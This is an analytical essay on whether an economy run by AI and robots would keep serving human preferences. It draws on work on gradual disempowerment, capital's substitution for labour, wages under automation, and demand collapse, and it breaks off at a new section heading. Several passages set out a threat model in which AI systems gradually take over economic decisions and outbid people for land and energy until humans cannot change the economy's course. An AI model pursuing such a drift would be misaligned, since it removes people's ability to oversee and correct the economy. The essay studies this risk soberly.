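# Whether an AI-driven economy will keep serving human preferences

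## What it means for an economy to serve human preferences

A market economy uses labour, machines and natural resources to produce goods and services, mostly those people will pay for. Until now it has also needed people to do the work, but artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics could end that need. Under full automation, machines could do every task that production needs, including building more machines. Capital, meaning everything productive besides human labour, such as machines, buildings, chips and robots, could then multiply without waiting for new workers to grow up and train. World output has grown by a few per cent a year in recent decades. Full automation might bring extraordinary growth, many times faster than that, for example 30% a year.

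An economy serves human preferences to the extent that what people want, individually or collectively, determines what it produces. This is separate from how fast it grows. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this property "alignment" in *Gradual Disempowerment* and examine it in whole economies, cultures and states. An economy can be aligned in this sense and still be cruel because, as they point out, markets contain no ethical prohibitions, and human demand still sustains a trafficking industry.

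### Wants with money behind them

Markets respond to wants through prices. When more people want coffee and can pay for it, the price rises, growers and roasters earn more, and some of them expand without anyone ordering them to. But a want affects prices only if people have money to spend on it. Suppose a thousand poor households would like a clinic and can together pay $50,000 a year for one, while a single rich household wants a private racetrack and can pay $5 million. A builder who follows prices builds the racetrack, because the rich household can pay a hundred times as much as the thousand poor households combined.

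Preferences therefore count in proportion to what people can spend, which depends on their wages and wealth. Wages make this weighting much more equal. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. A nurse in that quarter can still pay for groceries, rent and an occasional holiday from her wages. If wages disappeared and no other income replaced them, preferences would count in proportion to wealth alone, and hers would not count at all.

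### Four ties between an economy and its people

Four things make an economy respond to people: consumer spending, ownership, political rules and the need for workers. Consumer spending is the most visible.

Like spending, the need for workers gives people influence over the economy. A firm that wants staff has to offer pay and conditions that people will accept, and people can refuse to work in an industry they despise. Workers then spend the wages they earn. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee. Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup, thanks to a long chain of farmers, scientists, shippers and baristas who mostly act out of self-interest, and the customer has money for it mainly because she too does useful work.

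Ownership gives people a claim on profits and some say over what firms do. Christiano (2014) writes in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* that it would be surprising to find PepsiCo controlling 30% of the world's resources in pursuit of a mission that interests no human. His reason is that PepsiCo is a group of humans legally bound to act for other humans. Political rules cover what the market leaves out. A legislature can ban a product that sells well, tax one person to pay for another's clinic, or change who may own what.

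The ties between the economy and human preferences depend on one another. Household spending depends on wages, ownership depends on courts that enforce it, and governments raise much of their revenue from people who work. If machines do the work, the tie through labor disappears, and the tie through household spending weakens unless people replace their lost wages with income from property or the government.

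### Explicit and implicit influence

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish between explicit and implicit human influence. Explicit influence is deliberate steering, such as voting, boycotting a company, going on strike or buying products that fit one's values. Implicit influence comes from dependence. A firm needs staff and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can stray far from what those people will tolerate, even when nobody is trying to steer it. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more and is easier to miss, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

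The border between the two is blurry. The paper's opening claims list consumer choice as explicit influence, but everyday purchases later fall under implicit preferences. Strikes show the overlap more clearly, because workers call them on purpose, but a strike hurts an employer only if the employer cannot run the plant without the workers. Once machines can run the plant, workers still have the legal right to strike, but using it no longer puts pressure on the employer. Some explicit influence, such as voting, is sturdier, because a vote has the same weight whether or not the voter has a job, so long as officials honour the count.

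Two US statistics roughly indicate how far production still depends on people. For demand, Kulveit and colleagues cite consumer spending, at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year). The share was slightly lower in September 2025, at 68.18%, according to YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), which republishes official data. Consumers were spending at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues call the share fairly stable, but it has varied more over the longer term. The bureau's annual series, *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), puts it at 71.9% in 1939 and about 53% in 1942, after the government had turned industry over to war production. That shift moved almost a fifth of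 national output away from consumers in three years, which shows that a determined government can quickly override consumer spending through political rules.

On the supply side, Kulveit and colleagues put the labour share, the fraction of total income paid for work, at around 60% of US GDP and describe it as stable for over a century. Trammell and Patel write that across the developed world, capital's share of income has been between 20 and 40%, which leaves 60 to 80% for labour.

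Neither number measures who makes the decisions. If an AI agent (a system that buys, sells or manages on someone's behalf) picks a family's groceries, the purchase still counts as consumer spending. If managers approve whatever an AI system recommends, their salaries still count as labour income. Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to track measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much AI systems spend without human supervision.

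### The thesis of gradual disempowerment

Those proposals respond to a worry that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, even if no AI system rebels and no one seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment.

The loss of human influence over the economy begins with competition. A firm that hands decisions to a faster, cheaper AI system beats rivals that keep people in charge, and those rivals must do the same or fail. Employers and students who expect automation stop investing in human skills, which makes automation more attractive still. Wages fall, and households can buy less. A government could repair the damage by taxing AI profits and paying its citizens, but citizens would then depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. This would leave them weak in politics instead of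 in the market. Firms with growing profits can also lobby and advertise against such a policy. All of this can happen while every person acts sensibly and every AI system does exactly what its operators ask. In the extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues see a permanent loss of human influence that could plausibly lead to extinction.

The argument rests on incentives and doesn't estimate how likely the outcome is. Firms in any competitive industry face pressure to adopt cheaper methods. But people would see this happening and would still have votes and property for much of the process, so it is much less certain that they would fail to stop it. In *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing careers, 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are and gives several reasons for doubt. Advanced AI might help people solve the problem. AI systems that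 are not scheming against humanity may be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe on that scale. And some versions of "disempowerment" could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management.

### Four tests, and a case where they disagree

Whether that last possibility counts as success depends on which test we apply. One test is people's living standards, meaning how well they eat, how they are housed and how long they live. A second is people's share of resources, meaning the fraction of output that goes to provide what living people want. A third is how widely those resources are spread among people. A fourth is whether people can still change the economy's course if they come to dislike it.

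These tests can give conflicting results. During the worst years of the Depression, US consumer spending rose from 74% of GDP in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932, while GDP itself fell sharply.

Extraordinary growth could make people much richer even as they lose control of almost the whole economy. Suppose output grows 1,000-fold, which takes about 26 years at 30% a year and about 234 years at 3%. The present American pace is close to 3%; *GDP Price Index* (2026) gives annual rates of 2.5%, 2.2% and 3.4% for the first three quarters of 2026. Suppose also that all output goes to provide what people want at the start, but only 1% does by the end. The other 99% goes into mines, data centres and robot factories that serve no purpose any person chose. That 1% is still ten times the original output, so if the population has not changed, people are on average ten times richer than before, although they direct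 almost none of the economy.

This economy serves people very well if the measure is average living standards, but it has almost stopped serving them if the measure is their share of resources. Income could be distributed among people fairly equally or very unequally. If the richest tenth received 95% of the income that goes to people, the other nine-tenths would live on an average of a little over half the original average income, even though total output would be 1,000 times higher.

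Whether people can change course depends on why the 99% goes elsewhere. If citizens own the factories and have voted to reinvest nearly everything for a generation, they can vote to stop. If the firms run themselves and no government can tax them, nobody can change where the 99% goes. The statistics might look identical in both cases.

Speed makes the loss harder to notice and correct. If the share falls at a steady rate over the 26 years, people's own resources still grow by about 9% a year, which would feel like the greatest boom in history. The United States would hold six or seven presidential elections in that time, compared with nearly sixty over 234 years.

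Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome relative disempowerment, in which people keep substantial wealth in absolute terms while their influence over the economy dwindles. In absolute disempowerment, which is harsher, people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich. In the 1,000-fold example, people's share has to fall a long way before they are poorer than when they started.

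| People's share of output after 1,000-fold growth | Their resources compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 times as much |
| 10% | 100 times as much |
| 1% | 10 times as much |
| 0.1% | the same |
| 0.01% | one tenth |

The table overstates how well off people would be, because it assumes that growth makes everything plentiful at the same rate, and the supply of land is fixed. If the price of land rose in step with output, to 1,000 times its old level, people with ten times the money could afford only a hundredth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar route from relative to absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. They add that producers might let supply chains that only humans need deteriorate, since humans would be such minor customers.

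Short of that, relative disempowerment may still be bad for two reasons. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity would lose enormous potential even if quality of life never fell, because people could no longer direct resources to ends of their own. This will persuade readers who think humanity has large projects ahead of it, but perhaps not many others. Someone ten times richer than her grandmother may not care what the other 99% of the economy is for. A simpler reason is that people who cannot change the economy's course cannot defend the 1% they live on.

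### Where the question came from

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posted his essay on the blog Rational Altruist on 23 August 2014. He expected growth to speed up at least tenfold and human wages to fall, probably very far, and he thought that together these changes would leave people better off. He also predicted that human values would stop being the only goal-directed force shaping the future. He called this third change more speculative and probably negative, and he cared about it most. A few months earlier, in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) had suggested that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting consequences. Korinek (2018) brought a version of the problem to economists at a meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, he asked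 what forces make an economy serve machines as well as humans, and whether it needs humans at all. He listed a declining labour share among the signs that such a shift might have begun, which is hard to reconcile with the century of stability that Kulveit and colleagues report.

Kulveit and colleagues' January 2025 paper extended the question from the economy to culture and the state. On 29 December of that year, Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, returned to ownership, arguing that without strong redistribution, full automation would leave nearly everything to the richest and most patient savers. The two works differ over who displaces ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues think the debate has focused on small groups of powerful humans and neglected the chance that power passes to AI systems themselves. Trammell and Patel treat AI as property and ask who will own it. In the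 future they describe, human owners might still command all of the world's output, but the economy would stop serving people's preferences broadly long before humans as a group lost their share of resources.

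## How capital that replaces workers changes growth and pay

Until now, people who save and invest have usually raised the pay of people who do neither. Trammell and Patel explain why in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, using the example of carpenters and hammers. A workshop with more carpenters than hammers gains a lot from another hammer. Once every carpenter has one, another hammer adds little, and its owner has to find a carpenter who is free to use it. Hammer owners then earn less per hammer, and carpenters earn more. In the same way, anyone who adds capital slightly lowers all other owners' returns, and part of what those owners lose goes to workers.

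Under full automation, an owner who adds hammers doesn't need to find carpenters to use them. If robots can swing hammers and other robots can build both, the owner can add robots and hammers together without a shortage of workers lowering the return, although a shortage of land or metals still could. Carpenters also have to compete with the robots for work.

### How easily capital replaces labour

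Most real machines lie somewhere between the hammer and the robot. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using capital, firms use σ% more capital per worker. When σ is below 1, capital and labour mostly complement each other, and adding capital lowers the capital share (the fraction of income that goes to capital's owners), whereas adding capital raises that share when σ is above 1.

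A standard formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, turns this number into output and incomes:

Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. In this example, K and L both start at 1 and a is 0.4, so output starts at 1. If competition makes each unit of capital and labour earn what the last unit adds to output, owners receive 0.4 and workers 0.6. Capital then grows 100-fold while the number of workers and the technology stay the same.

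At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and output is 1 ÷ (0.4/100 + 0.6), or about 1.66. Capital contributes 0.004 of the 0.604 in the brackets, so its share of income falls from 40% to 0.7%. Owners earn 97% less from a hundred machines than from one, while workers earn 2.7 times as much as before.

At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half. The square root of 100 is 10, so output is (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)², or 21.2. Capital contributes 4 of the 4.6 in the brackets, which gives it 87% of income. Workers get the other 13%, or 2.76, which is 4.6 times the 0.6 they started with.

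| Elasticity of substitution | Output after capital grows 100-fold | Capital share | Wage compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.7% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 21.2 | 87% | 4.6 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 40.6 | 98.5% | the same |

Of these four cases, wages gain most at an elasticity of 1. When capital can hardly replace labour, most of the extra machines are nearly useless. When it replaces labour perfectly, extra machines don't raise a worker's output, so her pay doesn't change. Pay can therefore rise while the labour share falls, as happens at an elasticity of 2. Workers stop gaining from other people's investment only near the bottom of the table.

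### What the past shows

Most evidence puts the economy of the past in the upper part of that table. Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which covers 2,419 estimates of the elasticity from 77 studies between 1961 and 2017. Its finding that capital does not easily replace labour was very robust, at least for the United States. The estimates are far from independent, since there are about 31 per study, but other kinds of evidence agree. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which they would have had less reason to do if firms could make up for a shortage of workers by buying more machines. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady for centuries. If capital could multiply without workers, each improvement in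 technology would have permanently raised the growth rate.

The best-known dissenter is the economist Thomas Piketty, who thinks the elasticity has been above 1 for hundreds of years. In the middle of the 20th century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since. If the elasticity were below 1, the capital share should have risen, but it dipped. This is thin evidence against everything else, because it covers only two countries in one unusual period. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found that capital and its share did move in opposite directions once he excluded housing and corrected for wear and for changes in the price of capital goods.

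None of these estimates measures how easily an AI system could replace a worker, because they all come from machines that needed people somewhere. Trammell makes this point in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a 2026 interview. Nobody has yet fully automated anything if one counts the whole supply chain, including the people who made the machines that made the machines. Even in US computers and electronics, owners of capital receive only about half of the value when it is counted this way, and that fraction has been very stable.

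The labour share is a more direct measure, but economists disagree about whether it has fallen. In a 2023 study, Joachim Hubmer tries to explain a fall in the US share over recent decades. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, objects in Patel's interview that the share is still around 60% and that the accounting has changed a lot over the last 30 or 40 years. He cites a paper that applies one method throughout and finds no fall.

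The choice of method can change the measured labour share by a few percentage points. Suppose workers always receive two-thirds of what is left after firms replace worn-out equipment. If replacement takes 10% of output, the labour share of total output is 60%. If firms switch to computers and software that wear out or become obsolete sooner, and replacement takes 15%, the labour share falls to 56.7%, although workers and owners still split the remainder as before. Statisticians also have to guess how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for her work and how much is a return on her van and tools. Until such disputes are settled, a drift of a few percentage points is poor evidence either that automation has begun to displace labour or that it has not.

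### Growth when machines build machines

In an economy that needs workers, reinvesting more speeds up growth only temporarily, because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it. Full automation removes this limit. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) has the simplest model of this. Let A be the number of robots that one robot can build in a year if it does nothing else, s the fraction of output that goes into new robots, and δ the fraction of robots that wear out each year. The stock of robots grows at a yearly rate of sA − δ.

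The same formula is easier to use in terms of what owners earn. Their net return is what capital produces in a year after they have replaced what wore out, and their reinvestment rate is the fraction of that return they put into more capital instead of consuming it. Then

growth rate = reinvestment rate × net return

If the net return is 30% a year and owners reinvest 80% of it, the economy grows by 24% a year. In Trammell's terms, 100 robots might produce enough each year to build 40 more, while 10 wear out. Owners consume output worth 6 robots and build 34, 10 of which replace old ones, so the stock grows by 24. At that pace, output doubles about every three years and three months. If owners reinvested only a tenth of the return, growth would be 3%, about the current US rate.

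Under full automation, the choice of how much to consume also determines how fast the economy grows. The formula applies only while the return does not fall, which means as long as factories can get land, energy and materials at affordable prices.

### What a worker earns when computing power can do her job

The growth formula leaves out wages. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, calculates wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that people know how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work, including physical work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

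Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. He gives energy, food, logistics and science as likely examples. Supplementary work (called "accessory work" in a July 2025 draft) can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows, and its price does not rise without limit. Arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary, and he suggests that academic economics is too.

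Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. If only people ran power stations, electricity output would stay flat while everything else expanded with computing power. The price of electricity would rise until it became profitable to use computing power to run power stations too. This is consistent with the principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries can both gain from trade when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. The principle allows both sides to work in the same industry. When one trading partner is vastly larger than the other, as computers are here, it makes both goods and sets the price.

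Once machines do some of all the bottleneck work, output takes a very simple form. Leaving supplementary work aside,

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total supply of computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and A (a different quantity from the A in the growth formula) is the output from one unit of computing power. Before, computing power and people multiplied each other's contribution, so more computers made a worker more valuable. Now they simply add up. If Q and H are both 100, labour receives half of all income. If Q grows to 9,900 and H stays at 100, labour receives 1%, and each worker earns exactly what she did before. This is the bottom row of the elasticity table, but Restrepo reaches it from almost any starting point, including an economy in which capital and labour once needed each other badly.

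A worker's wage tends towards the cost of the computing power that could replace her. Suppose the computing power needed to do a translator's work for a year could otherwise produce $30,000 worth of goods. An employer who had to pay her $40,000 would use computers instead. If she earned $20,000, rival employers would bid up her wage, because each year of her work frees up computing power worth $30,000. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise machines would do it. Such work can offer a steady job but not rising pay. Either way, labour's share of income tends to zero.

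Restrepo also shows that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did in the old economy, so in a competitive market they would work outside the zone only if they earned at least as much there. Halving the computing power needed for every kind of work would not change wages, because each unit of computing power would produce twice as much. A worker loses when the computing power needed to do her kind of work falls faster than it does for other kinds.

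The argument is weakest on land, because a zone without AI needs fields, buildings and energy, and its members would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo concedes that the proof then fails for wages alone. Wages and land rents together would still rise, but people who own no land might not benefit. Trammell also expects wages to rise in the simplest models but thinks they could fall to zero.

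The total also doesn't show how individual workers fare. If computing power is scarce, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and software is the obstacle, each breakthrough automates a task at once. A radiologist might earn a large premium for years because her last remaining task is a bottleneck that machines can't do, then lose the whole premium as soon as they can.

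### Whether people would spend their money on each other

Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of human warmth. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine as skilled as the world's best were available at any hour. Many people might insist on one. Some goods and services are relational, meaning that buyers value them more because a human provides them. If people spend most of their money on those, labour could keep a large share of income even when machines can do everything else.

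Trammell sets out the strongest version of this idea before arguing against it. Its starting point is satiation, the point at which more of a good adds little or nothing for the person who has it. Let a person's satisfaction be

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now her consumption of machine-made goods, L is her consumption of human services, and e is the constant 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so she cares far more about the machine-made goods. Keep L at 1, since there is only one worker per person, and let prices follow what one more unit of each good is worth to her. When K is 1, 91% of her spending goes on machine-made goods. When K is 5, the figure is 48%. When K is 10, it is about 1%, because another fridge is worth almost nothing to someone with a warehouse full of them, while a concert ticket is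 worth as much as ever. The labour share rises towards 100%, although machines can do everything except be human. Robots could build all the other robots, and growth could be extremely fast, without changing this result.

Imas (2026) argues in *What will be scarce?* that rich economies will move some way in this direction. He compares the change with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to people wanting different things as they grow richer, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In a 2022 US survey of household spending, the richest fifth spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger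 for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas expects that the labour share may well shrink, but to something substantial rather than to zero.

His explanation is that people want some things partly because others cannot have them, and such wants are hard to satiate. He and Graelin Mandel tested how AI affects this by having participants bid real money for physical art prints. The researchers told some participants that a person had made the print and others that AI had. They also varied whether there was one copy or 500 (the number Imas gives in Patel's interview). Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. Imas concludes that buyers regard anything made with AI as reproducible, whatever the stated number of copies.

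The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one Imas needs. In the interview he says the number of copies made no difference for the AI prints, but his essay reports a 21% premium for a unique one. The essay also gives no sample size, so it's hard to judge the gap between 21% and 44%. The percentages measure how much people value being the sole owner. A person may pay 44% more for a unique print and still spend a smaller share of her income on art every year. An artist who makes one print instead of 500 may even sell less work in total.

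There is much stronger evidence that people prefer human work when they know a human made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews a large literature in which an AI label lowers people's ratings of paintings, music and headlines, in one case even when participants thought the works were indistinguishable. In a pretest described by Columbia Business School, participants generally could not tell 14 lesser-known works by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol from 14 AI-generated images in similar styles, even when they felt sure they could. The preference therefore depends on a label that buyers trust, which might be a problem for songs and essays, though not for live nurses or teachers.

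Trammell's main reply is that the example with K and L holds the list of machine-made goods fixed, while inventors keep adding to it. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who reasons that people will tire of horses, cheese and yurts, so one day they will spend nearly everything on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive a tiny share of spending, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. New goods like these keep raising the formula's ceiling of 10, and AI could raise it faster because it would design new goods as well as make them.

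He also gives a modern example. The Coca-Cola Company can limit the supply of its original drink as it likes, which is a stronger position than workers would have. The drink's share of US soda sales still fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, as rivals introduced new drinks. Hubmer's study, which both sides cite, fits this pattern. Richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but new uses for capital outweighed that tendency, and the labour share fell.

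Relational goods also compete for people's time. An evening spent listening to a human singer can't be spent on anything else, so if the alternatives become good enough, people may turn down the singer even when the ticket is free. Some wants that machines can serve may also never be satisfied, such as the desire for a longer life or for military equipment that outmatches a rival's. If those who have such wants also save the most, most spending will eventually reflect their preferences.

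Computing provides limited evidence for both views. Patel points out in the interview that the world's transistor count has grown at least a trillion-fold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, which looks like satiation. But he also says that an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, costs more to rent now than three years ago, even though better chips have since come out. People found a new use for computing, which raised its value.

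Much of the remaining disagreement is about how broad the category is. Trammell counts mainly performers, and notes that wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of US GDP. Imas thinks performers are the wrong example. He counts nurses, teachers, therapists and waiters, in sectors that employ nearly 50 million Americans, and expects the human part of such jobs to matter more once machines handle the paperwork. But hospitals employ nurses today largely because no machine can do the work, and nobody knows how much of a nurse's pay patients would still cover just to have a human. Imas says the data do not exist, and proposes asking people what they would pay for a service if a human did one particular task, and what they would pay if machines did everything.

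On present evidence, Trammell has the stronger argument about the long run. The household surveys cover only what richer people buy from the goods that exist today, so they cannot show what people will buy once new goods appear. Relational goods could still slow the fall in the labour share for decades.

### How likely extraordinary growth is

Growth of 30% a year would require more than capable AI. Machines would have to do every task in their own production, and the net return on capital would have to be at least 30% a year even if owners reinvested all of it. If they reinvested 80%, the return would have to be at least 37.5%.

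Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^15 operations per second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and an estimated 10^21 in early 2023. It therefore grew by about 29% a year until 2007 and about 54% a year afterwards. World output grew by only a few per cent a year, as his theory predicts while people still do essential work that machines cannot. In his fully automated economy, output would grow as fast as computing power, and faster if AI also did the science. In that case, if computing power grew at 20% a year, output could grow at 30%, for example, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

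The 54% growth rate is a poor guide to growth in such an economy. Computing could grow that fast partly because it was a small industry that drew engineers, factories and electricity from a much larger economy. Once computing made up most of the economy, it could grow only as fast as machines could build more machines.

Restrepo's figures also suggest how far off that economy may be. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain. Eight billion brains would therefore have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing capacity of early 2023. If computing capacity grows 54% a year, it would reach that level between about 2049 and 2060. AI systems may need far less or far more computing power than a brain to do the same work, so these dates are only a rough guide.

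Forecasts vary even more. Trammell cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers, published by Grace and colleagues in 2025, whose median date for the full automation of labour is soon after 2100. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey. But Trammell and Patel write that if forecasters and AI developers are right, a world in which capital truly replaces labour is probably coming soon. Imas reports that a recent comparison of economists' forecasts for the labour market also found disagreement in every direction.

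Current statistics show little sign that AI has changed employment or growth. In Patel's interview, Imas describes work by the Budget Lab at Yale that finds barely any visible effect of AI on employment, apart from a possible slowdown in the hiring of junior programmers. US output is growing at its usual pace. But the statistics would also look like this shortly before a rapid change if people remained a bottleneck until the last essential tasks were automated, so they are weaker evidence about the next twenty years than about the present.

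If full automation arrives, growth well above today's 3% is likely, because even a 10% net return, mostly reinvested, would more than double the current rate. Growth of 30% would require robots and factories that can replace themselves within about three years, and enough land, energy and materials to sustain it. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income today, so resources are not yet a tight limit. But at 30% growth the economy would expand 1,000-fold in a little over 26 years, so it could reach resource limits within a single working life. Extraordinary growth this century is a serious possibility, but it is more likely to last a few decades than to continue permanently.

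## Whether an economy needs human customers

A common reassurance about full automation is that firms will have to keep people prosperous, because otherwise nobody could buy what the machines make. Others agree that firms need human customers, but predict that firms will lay off those customers and bring the economy down. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that mass-market production must decline under full automation because workers and customers are the same people. Imas first encountered the idea in a book by Jaron Lanier, in which the economy shrinks because most people cannot buy what technology can produce.

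The argument reached Wall Street in February 2026 with Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a memo written as if in June 2028 and presented as a scenario, not a prediction. In it, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Firms have laid off office workers and spent the savings on AI. The laid-off workers buy less, so the firms that used to sell to them buy more AI to protect their profits. A product manager who earned $180,000 now earns $45,000 driving for Uber. The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities dismissed the memo as ignorant of basic macroeconomics, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026).

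### Why firms would not protect their customers

Even if the economy did need human customers, no single firm would have much reason to look after them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which every firm can see that layoffs destroy demand. The ratios in the following example come from that paper.

Suppose ten firms compete, and each can save $35,000 a year by replacing a worker who earns $50,000 with an AI system that costs $15,000. The worker recovers 30% of her lost pay from a new job or benefits, so her income falls by $35,000. She would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales. The firm that dismissed her loses only a tenth of this, $1,750, and its rivals lose the rest.

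Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, and a firm stops automating when the extra difficulty costs as much as the firm gains, which here is at $33,250. The ten firms together would earn most if each stopped at $17,500, so they automate almost twice as much as would be best for them collectively. A promise to automate less would not help, because each firm would profit from breaking it whatever the others did.

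This undermines the reassurance, but it does not show that demand will collapse. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's goods. With the numbers above, total sales would stop falling once owners spent half their profits there, ignoring the difficulty of handing over tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their simplifications as conservative and think the real problem is likely to be worse. But their model covers a single period, so it leaves out investment for the future, which is the most obvious thing that could replace lost customers.

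### What a collapse would take

In an example from Citrini's memo, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million saved on payroll, $15 million goes to AI and pays for chips, buildings and electricity. If sales hold up, the other $15 million becomes profit, which the owners can spend on themselves, invest or leave idle. Total spending falls only if they leave it idle. Demand would therefore collapse only if owners wanted nothing more for themselves and their savings did not turn into investment either.

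Imas builds a model in which both conditions hold. He starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. Once machines do both jobs, the workers have nothing to spend. The owners still want only 200 items a day, though the machines could produce 10,000.

The full model, before he adds investment, has output equal to what people buy:

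output = basic consumption ÷ (1 − fraction of each extra dollar that people spend)

Basic consumption is the part of consumption that does not depend on income. It rises when prices fall, but only up to a ceiling. Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. When workers receive 60% of income, average spending is 62 cents of each extra dollar, and basic consumption of 38 gives an output of 100. If AI then cuts the workers' share to 5% and prices by 30%, average spending drops to 23.5 cents, basic consumption rises only to 40, and output falls to about 52.

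That result depends heavily on how soon people have enough. If basic consumption rises only from 38 to 40, output starts to fall once the labour share drops below 57%. That threshold is 33% if basic consumption rises by half, and about 6% if it doubles. Like Trammell, Imas thinks new goods can keep creating new wants, so he doubts that people will stop wanting more.

He then allows owners to invest. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half, which he considers unrealistic unless many more profitable opportunities appear. Interest rates cannot fall far enough to persuade firms to build for customers who have no money, and output drops to about 37.

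But full automation could supply those opportunities. In the earlier example of 100 robots, 85% of output went into new robots. If capital earns 30% a year without workers, borrowing to build is worthwhile even when interest rates are well above zero.

The weakness in this reply is that if robots are valuable only for the fish they will one day catch, owners who will never want more fish have no reason to build more robots. But investment would stop only if every owner were permanently satisfied. If a few always want more, even if only a larger fortune, they will keep investing, and their part of the economy will grow while the rest stands still. Imas himself concludes that advanced AI will probably not shrink the economy, though weak demand could slow its growth. He expects automation to be gradual and governments to step in before output falls.

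### People as savers

Workers also supply some of the savings that pay for new capital. Imas summarises a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save out of their wages for old age. Longer-lasting software first raises programmers' pay but later competes with them, which lowers wages and therefore savings. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then drops to 4.2% below its starting point, with 65% less physical capital. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

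In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when automation can continue without workers' savings. They call this point breakaway, and it comes when the owners of machines and AI systems save enough to maintain what they have and pay for further automation.

Suppose output is 100, this investment costs 30, and owners save half of their income. If ordinary capital earns 40 and AI systems that do human work earn 15, owners save 27.5, and workers have to supply the other 2.5. If the AI systems' earnings rise to 30, owners save 35 and can fund the investment alone, although workers still earn 30 in wages. An economy could therefore stop needing workers' savings well before it stopped needing their work. Automation can even bring breakaway closer while lowering total output, if it moves enough income from workers to owners. This calculation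 covers only whether there is enough saving, not what would make the investment worthwhile.

### How machines could replace human customers

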